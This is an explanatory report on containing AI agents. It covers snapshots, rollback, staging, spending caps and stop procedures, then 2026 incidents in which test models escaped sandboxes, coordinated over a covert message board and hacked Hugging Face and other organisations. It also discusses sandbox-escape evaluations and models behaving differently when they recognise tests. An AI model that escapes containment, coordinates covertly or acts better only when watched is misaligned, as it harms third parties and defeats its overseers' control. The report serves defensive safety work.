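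A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen, so Replit's seven days seem better for important data. The extra storage usually costs little. Data that a company must erase promptly, such as a customer's personal details, may need an exception that a person approves.

### Snapshots in milliseconds

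Nightly backups are too infrequent for an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute. A snapshot of the sandbox can save its files and the memory of its running programs after each step. The saved files and memory have to come from the same moment, because a program restored without its files may try to use files that no longer exist.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, found that one step by a coding agent changed on average about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files and adds an empty layer on top to record later edits, so it can undo those edits by switching back to the earlier layers. For memory, it keeps a paused copy of the agent's program that shares all unchanged memory with the running one.

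Saving a snapshot takes 10.83 ms, which fits into the time the agent spends waiting for its model, and restoring one takes 1.86 ms on average. Restoring takes 425 ms and 644 ms in two sandboxes that save the whole virtual machine.

These figures come from recorded runs in which agents repaired bugs in open-source Python projects, trying several solutions and backtracking when one failed. An average run had about 26 snapshots and 28 rollbacks. Dong and colleagues wanted to speed up this kind of search and the training of agents, so they tested how fast and accurately DeltaBox restores a sandbox. They didn't test whether anyone would spot a harmful action in time to reverse it. DeltaBox restores only the project's files and the agent's own programs, so it doesn't undo anything the agent did on other computers.

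### When to roll back

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) automates the decision to roll back by treating each command as a transaction, which either finishes or changes nothing. The sandbox runs harmless commands directly and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command reports an error, the sandbox restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

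Yan reports a 100% success rate for rollback, based on 20 deliberately caused failures in a 250-megabyte Python project, with a very small model of about 26 million parameters. Twenty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

The bigger limitation is that the rollback depends on a command reporting failure. A command that deletes the wrong folder normally reports success, so unless it is on the blocked list, the sandbox keeps the deletion and discards its only copy of the folder. The design therefore works much better for failed installations and half-finished edits than for harmful commands that succeed. The sandbox is also slower than Yan's overhead figure of 14.5% suggests, since the measured times are 4.69 seconds without it and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of that increase comes from copying the folder, which DeltaBox's layers would avoid.

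### Trying changes before committing them

Another approach is to keep the agent's changes provisional until someone has checked them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds the changes in a staging area, where the user can review them before accepting or discarding them. The agent itself can also inspect what each command changed and return to an earlier snapshot. Rashidi notes that the YoloFS team reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. Users should pay more attention to one review of a finished set of changes than to a long series of prompts, just as Claude Code's users object to whole plans far more often than to single actions.

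*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to network requests. A monitor outside the agent's virtual machine releases or refuses each action that a written policy clearly covers, and holds the rest while the agent keeps working. It applies held file changes to a copy that only the agent sees. If a request would only return a confirmation, the monitor holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply.

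Waiting before approving an action gives the monitor more evidence. Suppose an online guide tells an agent to add a script that runs whenever the agent records a change to the code. Many projects have such scripts, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. If the monitor keeps the script out of the real project at first, and the script later tries to send out a private key, the monitor can refuse the request and discard the script.

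On AgentDojo, the office-work test used for CaMeL in the previous section, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Agents completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. They completed only 42.7% when KAIROS refused every action the policy didn't clearly allow. It added about 2 ms per operation. By default, another AI model decides what to do with held actions, and an attacker may be able to manipulate that model. The monitor also can't hold a request if the agent can't continue without the real answer, so it has to decide on such requests before sending them.

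Changes that pass a check may still fail in use, so many software companies release them gradually. If an AI agent writes a new checkout page and the shop shows it to 1% of its 100,000 daily customers, a fault that takes a day to find affects about 1,000 people. Gradual release doesn't limit the damage from a change to a database that all the customers share.

### What no rollback can reach

How much a company can undo depends on who controls the thing the agent changed:

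| Action | Available remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in the sandbox | Restore a snapshot | Usually nothing |
| Deleting a live database | Restore a backup | An outage and the loss of recent changes |
| Booking the wrong flight | Cancel it | A fee |
| Paying a fraudster | Ask the bank to recover the money | Often the whole loss |
| Publishing customers' data | Take the page down | Every copy already made |

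Compensation, an idea from database theory, is a new action that makes up for an earlier one, though it may do so only partly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of cancelling a booking and sending a correction after a mistaken email. There may be no way to compensate for a disclosure. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a file on the agent's computer doesn't prove that the file's disclosure has been undone.

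Another reason harm to third parties is hard to reverse is that they may have acted on the mistake before anyone corrected it. In the ASD incident, an agent removed a customer from a waiting list. Even if staff had been able to put the customer back, the customer might already have missed an appointment.

Rollback can cause new harm. An agent that pays a bill and then returns to a snapshot from before the payment has no memory of paying, so it may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, describes duplicated actions like this as a known failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism. A company can prevent double payments by recording each payment outside the snapshot under a unique number, so that the bank or a proxy rejects a second attempt with the same number.

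The company has to rely on checks beforehand for actions it can't undo. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. To keep approval requests rare, a company might require them only for large payments, publication and messages to new recipients.

### Capping money and actions

Caps limit the losses from actions that get past these checks. Huang and Zhou limit request rates and spending in the outermost layers of containment, around the sandbox and the network rules. A faulty agent that makes ten payments of $500 a minute would pay out $300,000 in an hour. A cap of 20 payments an hour would reduce that to $10,000.

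The bank or a proxy has to enforce a spending cap, because the agent may ignore an instruction to spend less. The company needs both a cap on each agent and a shared cap on all of them. A cap will sometimes stop legitimate work on a busy day, so someone has to be available to raise it.

A cap on the number of actions limits the damage from a long series of small mistakes. It would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single command. Deletions that large need a delay or a second person's approval.

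### Stopping the agent

Lemkin's code freeze was in effect an order to stop, but it depended on the agent's cooperation. A reliable stop has to use a method the agent can't block, such as pausing its virtual machine from the host and cutting its network connection at the proxy. Staff also have to cancel its access tokens and any jobs it has started elsewhere, or a scheduled payment may still go out. Pausing is usually better than shutting down, because it preserves the machine's memory for investigators and lets the work resume after a false alarm. But an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both inconsistent, so staff may also need to roll back the changes.

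Someone on duty also needs the authority to stop the agent without first finding a senior manager, and shouldn't face blame for a reasonable false alarm. Without a deadline for deciding whether to stop the agent, staff may keep investigating while it keeps working. Some people have proposed giving governments the power to order a shutdown, but that power would depend on the company having a working shutdown procedure.

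In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a deadline for pausing the training and testing of its more capable models with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that automated monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing by default is sensible because investigators often can't tell early on whether a problem is real. OpenAI doesn't say who makes the decision if the three teams disagree.

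Thirty minutes is still a long time for software. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between the first sign of trouble and the alert, so the activity could continue for about an hour. If each agent takes ten actions a minute, the totals are:

| Agents running | Actions in 30 minutes | Actions in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 380,000 | 114 million | 228 million |

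The last row is plausible. Dong and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs more than 380,000 sandboxes at once on its platform for training agents. Most of the actions would presumably be harmless even during an incident, but if one in 10,000 did damage, 1,000 agents would take 30 damaging actions in half an hour and 60 in an hour.

The deadline would therefore work better if software paused the affected agents as soon as a top-priority alert went out, and people then had 30 minutes to decide whether to resume them. Frequent false alarms would make pausing expensive, especially if each one halted a large training run. A cheaper version would let the agents keep computing inside their sandboxes and hold only their outgoing actions, as KAIROS does, until someone had investigated.

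## Containing models inside the company that builds them

OpenAI set its 30-minute deadline after containment failed inside the company. In July 2026, models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two weeks or so, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems. All the incidents began in tests of hacking ability, and none involved a product that customers were using.

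### Why training and testing are harder to contain

To find out how dangerous a model could be, a company has to test it without the safeguards that customers get, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could do the task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the protections missing from the tests behind the July incident included the standing instructions given to a product's agent, the classifiers that block hacking requests, the second model that reviews risky actions, and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. A test sandbox therefore has to hold a less restrained model than any customer uses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points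 out that a training sandbox may hold a model that hasn't finished its safety training.

Tests of hacking ability also favour persistence. Anthropic notes that such tests push models to probe their surroundings and work around obstacles. In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, models must find and exploit flaws in software. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. An agent that keeps working on a task it can't solve is likely to try things nobody intended.

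Companies run so many tests that even rare failures become likely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so a team that checked a few hundred runs would probably have found none of them.

All these runs need software packages, datasets and computing clusters, and providing them through shared services is cheaper and faster than giving each run its own. Researchers also change their experiments constantly and want access quickly, which leaves little time for security reviews. OpenAI's technical report on the incident warns that gaps often open by accident, through human error or a combination of seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

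Anthropic had trouble keeping up too. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments (tasks and the settings in which a model attempts them) faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

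Training rewards whatever gets a high score, so a model trained in a faulty sandbox may learn to look for faults and keep doing so after the sandbox is repaired. OpenAI found that, during one training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and training reinforced this behaviour. Anthropic tested the idea more generally by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

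### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The models got out through a shared service, an internal store of software packages that many sandboxes used. OpenAI's two August accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others and sees cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
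| 4–7 July | The shared service fails, staff discover a breach and repair it, and the tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

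The evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

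The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, changed its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. The company began rebuilding the entire cluster and reported no effect on customer data.

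The agents probably did far less damage than their access allowed, because they were looking for ways to pass a test. Agents with the same access and a different aim might have tampered with models that other companies download. Hugging Face avoided this through luck rather than because of the sandboxes.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. But OpenAI had already received several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize the messages were important, although another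 team had seen some of them in May.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after seeing this behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they failed to act on an alert. The 30-minute deadline addresses that failure more directly.

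The independent review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of them.

### How a shared service joins sandboxes together

The agents were supposed to work alone, each in its own sandbox. But each could write to the package store and read what the others had written there, so for containment purposes their sandboxes formed a single compartment.

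An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If their sandboxes are truly separate, an average of 1.2 agents will get out. If the agents can share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 70%:

**1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70**

But if one does succeed, all 1,200 can follow. The average number of agents that get out rises from 1.2 to about 840.

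Real agents won't share perfectly, and some in OpenAI's records declined to take part. But the example assumes that each agent finds a complete way out alone. Agents that can combine partial discoveries are more likely to find one, so the example may understate the danger.

Engineers can look for these hidden connections by checking whether one sandbox can read anything that another can change, directly or through a chain of services. If it can, the two belong to the same compartment. Likely connections include package stores, web caches, logs and the programs that schedule jobs. Many agents only need to read from such services. An agent that installs a package, for instance, doesn't need to add files to the store. Giving each run its own temporary copy of the store would separate the runs further, but it would use more storage and make runs slower to start.

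Making a service read-only still leaves covert channels of the kind Lampson described, such as the load on a machine. These are usually much slower and less convenient than a shared file, so removing the shared file is still worthwhile.

A shared service may also have more access than the sandboxes it serves. If a sandbox has no internet connection but can use a service that has one, the sandbox has indirect internet access, which OpenAI calls "transitive" access. An engineer who inspects only the sandbox's network settings will miss it.

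OpenAI's repairs in early July show why closing a known flaw isn't enough. Staff blocked the weaknesses they had found, removed a login that many sandboxes shared, and rebuilt the service. But sandboxes could still use the rebuilt service, and agents reached the internet again a day after the tests resumed. On 20 July, OpenAI cut the sandboxes off from the service and later removed it from that research environment.

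### OpenAI's redesign

The technical report's main security lesson is not to assume that any single control is fully reliable. OpenAI assumed that an attacker or a model could take over any one job, service or computer, perhaps through a flaw nobody knows about yet, and designed its new research environment to keep the other controls working if that happens.

#### Virtual machines for untrusted code

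On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring the affected research environment to run high-risk or untrusted code from a model in a virtual machine. In August, it extended this stronger isolation to software that a model's output could compromise. One example might be a program that grades a model's answers, since it has to process whatever the model has written. If the program ran outside the sandbox, a malicious answer could compromise it there.

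#### Two independent network layers

One set of network controls operates at the sandbox and another across the whole computing cluster. If each layer failed one time in 100 and the failures were independent, both would fail together only one time in 10,000. But if engineers generated both sets of rules from the same settings file, a single mistake could make both fail. OpenAI has therefore made the firewall controls independent and added restrictions to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

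#### No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work

OpenAI uses technical controls to block high-risk and untrusted jobs from connecting to the internet, directly or indirectly. If a task needs online material, the job may use a cached internet service, which supplies stored copies. Other research jobs may also use this service, and OpenAI can allow them to fetch live pages on a case-by-case basis.

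This compromise still allows a good deal of research, but the cache is itself a shared service. OpenAI has to make sure that one job can't use it to leave data for another, and that a high-risk job can't get live pages through it. The rule also depends on staff classifying jobs correctly, because a job wrongly labeled low-risk would get too much access.

#### Isolated or replaced shared services

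OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service that high-risk jobs can still reach, so that none offers an easier way around the boundary. It has also cut back standing privileges, which give an account access all the time rather than only for a particular task. Of the four changes, this one addresses the July failure most directly, because the sandboxes could all write to the same store and stronger virtual machines would have done little to separate them.

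OpenAI has also added sensors to its machines that check for programs gaining extra privileges, and decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them. It is building a tool to stop every test of a given type across the company, so that responders don't have to find and stop each one separately.

The strictest controls apply to all work related to hacking or to Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Astra was not involved in the July incident. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems is hard to contain in any sandbox, because the sandbox has flaws too.

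In October, OpenAI described an "offline world" for training and testing, and reported that it had set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for a company to find such weaknesses in a deliberate exercise than by accident, but the results suggest that the redesign was still far from secure when the exercise began.

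The July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, EconoTimes' summary of the company's November account. The incident alone is fairly weak evidence for such a general claim, because the environments were not really isolated from one another. The October findings are better evidence, since they came from a system that OpenAI had designed with these attacks in mind. Either way, it makes sense to keep monitoring the models inside.

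### Test environments run by someone else

Anthropic's three incidents involved a simpler weakness. The test environments, run by the outside testing company Irregular, had internet access by mistake, so the models didn't have to break through any barrier to get online. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither had checked the connections properly.

In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside computers. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its old test records. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified the incidents the next day. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations,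 and neither had noticed anything.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The newest stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed it, and Claude Opus 4.7 continued attacking in all four of its runs. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging but acknowledges that three cases prove little. The incidents don't justify relying on a model to notice that its sandbox is open.

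Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has made several changes to its own systems that resemble OpenAI's:

- Its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.
- Fewer people and automated programs have standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.
- It has retired some shared internal services and old infrastructure.
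- Internal services have to verify one another's identity before they communicate.

This list is only partly a response to the incidents, since Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April and had done most of the work before July. The effort did not prevent the incidents because they happened on another company's computers, where Anthropic's default block on outgoing traffic didn't apply. Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, "above all" outside ones.

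After the incidents, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It also built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of Anthropic's recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used several misconfigurations, though without compromising anything outside the sandbox. The company now asks outside testers to follow the same precautions.

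Some tests require internet access, so blocking it is not an option. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests of unreleased models, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted targets.

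#### Meta's case

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third such case in recent weeks. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that it was investigating.

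Irregular was therefore the outside tester in both Anthropic's and Meta's cases. Whether a single error caused both is unclear, but a supplier that serves several frontier companies can pass the same weakness to all of them, much as a package store can connect separate sandboxes. A company that audits only its own environment will miss such a weakness. Before a test, it needs to know who controls the tester's network settings and check for itself that forbidden connections fail.

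Two days after the disclosure, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, questioning the company's sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Authorising such a test means deciding that a particular model may run without its usual restrictions, and that decision should depend on whether the test environment is strong enough to replace them.

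### Google DeepMind's precautions

Google DeepMind published its plan for controlling its own agents on 18 June, before any of these disclosures. The plan treats an advanced agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee with sensitive access, and assumes it might try to evade oversight or copy itself. The Miami Herald's *Google DeepMind prepares for risk of AI agents going rogue* notes that the plan is a precaution rather than a response to an incident at the company.

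The strength of the safeguards depends on the agents' capabilities and how much harm an action could do. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* reports that staff may review low-risk actions afterwards, while high-risk actions may need a system that can block them immediately. Permissions might also change with the task. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that a security executive at the company imagined an agent that may open a database for one job and lose that access minutes later when it starts another. This would apply least privilege to each task, and it would need a monitor that can recognise normal behaviour in every kind of work.

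Google DeepMind's prototype monitor has examined about a million coding tasks after the fact, referring suspicious cases to people. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that most flagged cases involved agents that had misunderstood their instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively. The company used the findings to develop a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, with protections against unintended actions such as deleting data.

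Reviewing actions afterwards helps show what agents do, but it would be too slow for an incident like OpenAI's, where the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days. The absence of a known incident at Google DeepMind is not strong evidence that its environments are secure, because Anthropic had no known incidents of this kind either until it searched its records.

### What remained unfinished

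OpenAI resumed its research in stages, with considerable delays. It had paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. By late October, it said it had resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

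OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still makes sandboxes the main protection during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, but only "most" internal and external uses overall. The remaining internal uses are presumably less dangerous, since a model without tools can't act on other systems directly. In August, OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as a goal and was still building a system to end a test when the staff on call don't respond.

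Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier. The company was also still correcting the misconfigurations it had found and building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

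## Testing whether the containment holds

A sandbox's settings show what its builders meant it to block, but the incidents of 2026 showed that what it actually blocks can be different for months. Anthropic and its outside tester, Irregular, both believed their test environments were offline, and neither had checked properly.

On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. The practices apply to tests of hacking ability, but most would suit any sandbox that holds a capable agent.

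### Checks before a run

Before every evaluation, the tester verifies that the sandbox can connect only to the model's API and holds no API keys. The tester should run a small program inside the sandbox that tries a list of forbidden connections and confirms that each one fails. Reading the settings is not enough, because a sandbox with no internet connection may still have indirect access through a shared service, as OpenAI's did. The program should also try a permitted connection. If that fails too, the network may be down, and the other failures are little evidence that the filter works.

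Next, the tester confirms that the task can be solved. According to Anthropic, when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to finish, which makes them more likely to go beyond the test's intended scope. Running a known solution from start to finish in the same environment would show that the task is solvable. This check wouldn't remove tasks that are possible but too hard for the model, which can lead an agent to do much the same thing.

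The third step is to test the boundary. The model that is due for evaluation first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. Testers then ask it to try to get out, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, so a model that gets out only reaches another closed environment. The outer sandbox should preferably use a different type of wall, since a flaw that lets the model through the inner wall would also let it through an identical outer wall. An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, so Anthropic advises testing the boundary at length beforehand.

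This step relies on the model to try hard and report honestly. Testers could check both by planting a harmless weakness. If the model misses or hides it, testers can't conclude much from the model reporting no others.

Before the evaluation starts, the tester tells the model which targets and actions are in scope. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false. In the July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. During the evaluation, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the evaluation if the model goes out of scope.

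Finally, the tester repeats the checks after every change. OpenAI plans to test its research environment continuously, because gaps can open there by accident. If staff check once a week, a gap that opens at a random time stays open for three and a half days on average, longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face. A nightly check cuts the average to 12 hours. The long boundary test is too slow to repeat that often, but a company can run the connection check automatically after each change and run the long test only after changes to the model, the walls or the shared services.

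Searching the records afterwards is a useful safeguard, but it can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July review of about 141,000 test records overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident in that set, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding known incidents again is a sensible check on the method, but with only four, a search that catches half of such incidents would still find them all about 6% of the time.

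### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run an agent 3,000 times and it never crosses the boundary. If every run has the same probability *p* of failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

**(1 − p)^3,000**

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a shortcut, they can divide three by the number of clean runs:

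| Clean runs | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this still allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Containment that holds in 3,000 test runs could still fail a thousand times in a million runs of ordinary operation. A million runs is not unusual for a frontier company, given that Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts.

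The calculation also overstates how much most real tests show, because their runs are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated a hundred times each. If repeated runs of a task always turned out the same way, the testers would have only 30 results, and the failure rate on new tasks could be as high as about 10%. Testers therefore usually learn more from varying the tasks and the set-up than from repeating the same ones.

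### When the estimate expires

A flaw in a sandbox is present from one test to the next, so the measured failure rate reflects how often a particular model finds and uses it. A model that is better at finding flaws will have a different rate in the same sandbox.

Successive models can differ greatly in how well they find flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla had already used several generations of Claude to find bugs in its Firefox browser, and each round had left fewer to find, but one of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 had examined a sandbox for a month and found nothing, that would be weak evidence about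 what 5.2 might find.

Tests of sandboxes have also produced surprises. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine and concluded that an off-the-shelf one is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Anthropic has found that hypervisors hold up in its products, but most of its customers' agents aren't trying to get out.

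A change to the environment also invalidates the estimate, because replacing a package store or adding a connector may create a flaw that no earlier run could have found, however capable the model was. In both cases, bad results stay valid longer than good ones, because a stronger model can probably cross any boundary that a weaker one has crossed, until somebody repairs it.

### Layers that fail together

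Testing a strong boundary directly takes many runs. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates takes far fewer, but the result is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two independent layers that each fail 1% of the time would both fail 0.01% of the time. Showing directly that the pair fails that rarely would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Showing that each layer fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 such runs per layer, or 600 altogether.

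The shortcut works only if the layers fail independently, which those 600 runs can't establish. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a mistake in a shared settings file. That cause arises 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each layer, coincide about 0.008% of the time (0.009 × 0.009). Both layers therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times the rate if all failures were independent.

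| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

If the layers fail from a shared cause, the third layer hardly helps. The company would gain much more by finding and removing that cause, even if it had to do without the third layer.

Engineers can look for shared causes of failure by listing what each layer depends on. Two filters may run on one kernel, the same engineer may have approved both, or a monitor may use the same model it watches. Engineers can also break one layer deliberately, inside a second sandbox, and see whether the other layer still blocks what it should.

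### Whether the model would leave

A boundary test measures whether a model can escape containment when testers ask it to. Anthropic has also begun to measure whether models leave without being asked. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Anthropic now runs this evaluation on new models before deployment.

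Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

These figures, which probably come from Siren, cover only one of the behaviours it measures. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that Siren separately measures reaching outside (or trying to), using something found there, and using it without a reasonable justification. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. They used what they found without justification in only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The 21–32% rate matters most for containment, because a model that looks around outside and then withdraws has still shown that the containment can be breached, and the next model may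 not withdraw.

The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rates probably exaggerate what happens in everyday work, though perhaps not by much for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. That is close to its 25.8% rate in the tempting scenarios, but the tasks were different, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

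#### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Pogorelec's figures come with the warning that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal state, on records from a separate set of behavioural tests. In 43% of those records, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

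A rough calculation gives some idea of how much test awareness could matter. Suppose Mythos 5 never recognised the sandbox test, while Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly when it recognises a test and exactly as badly as Mythos 5 when it doesn't. To bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios. If it recognised only 43%, as in the behavioural tests, the rate would fall to about 22%, and awareness would explain a little under half of the improvement. But a weakened sandbox with a prize outside may be easier to recognise than an ordinary behavioural test, and the tools may miss some awareness.

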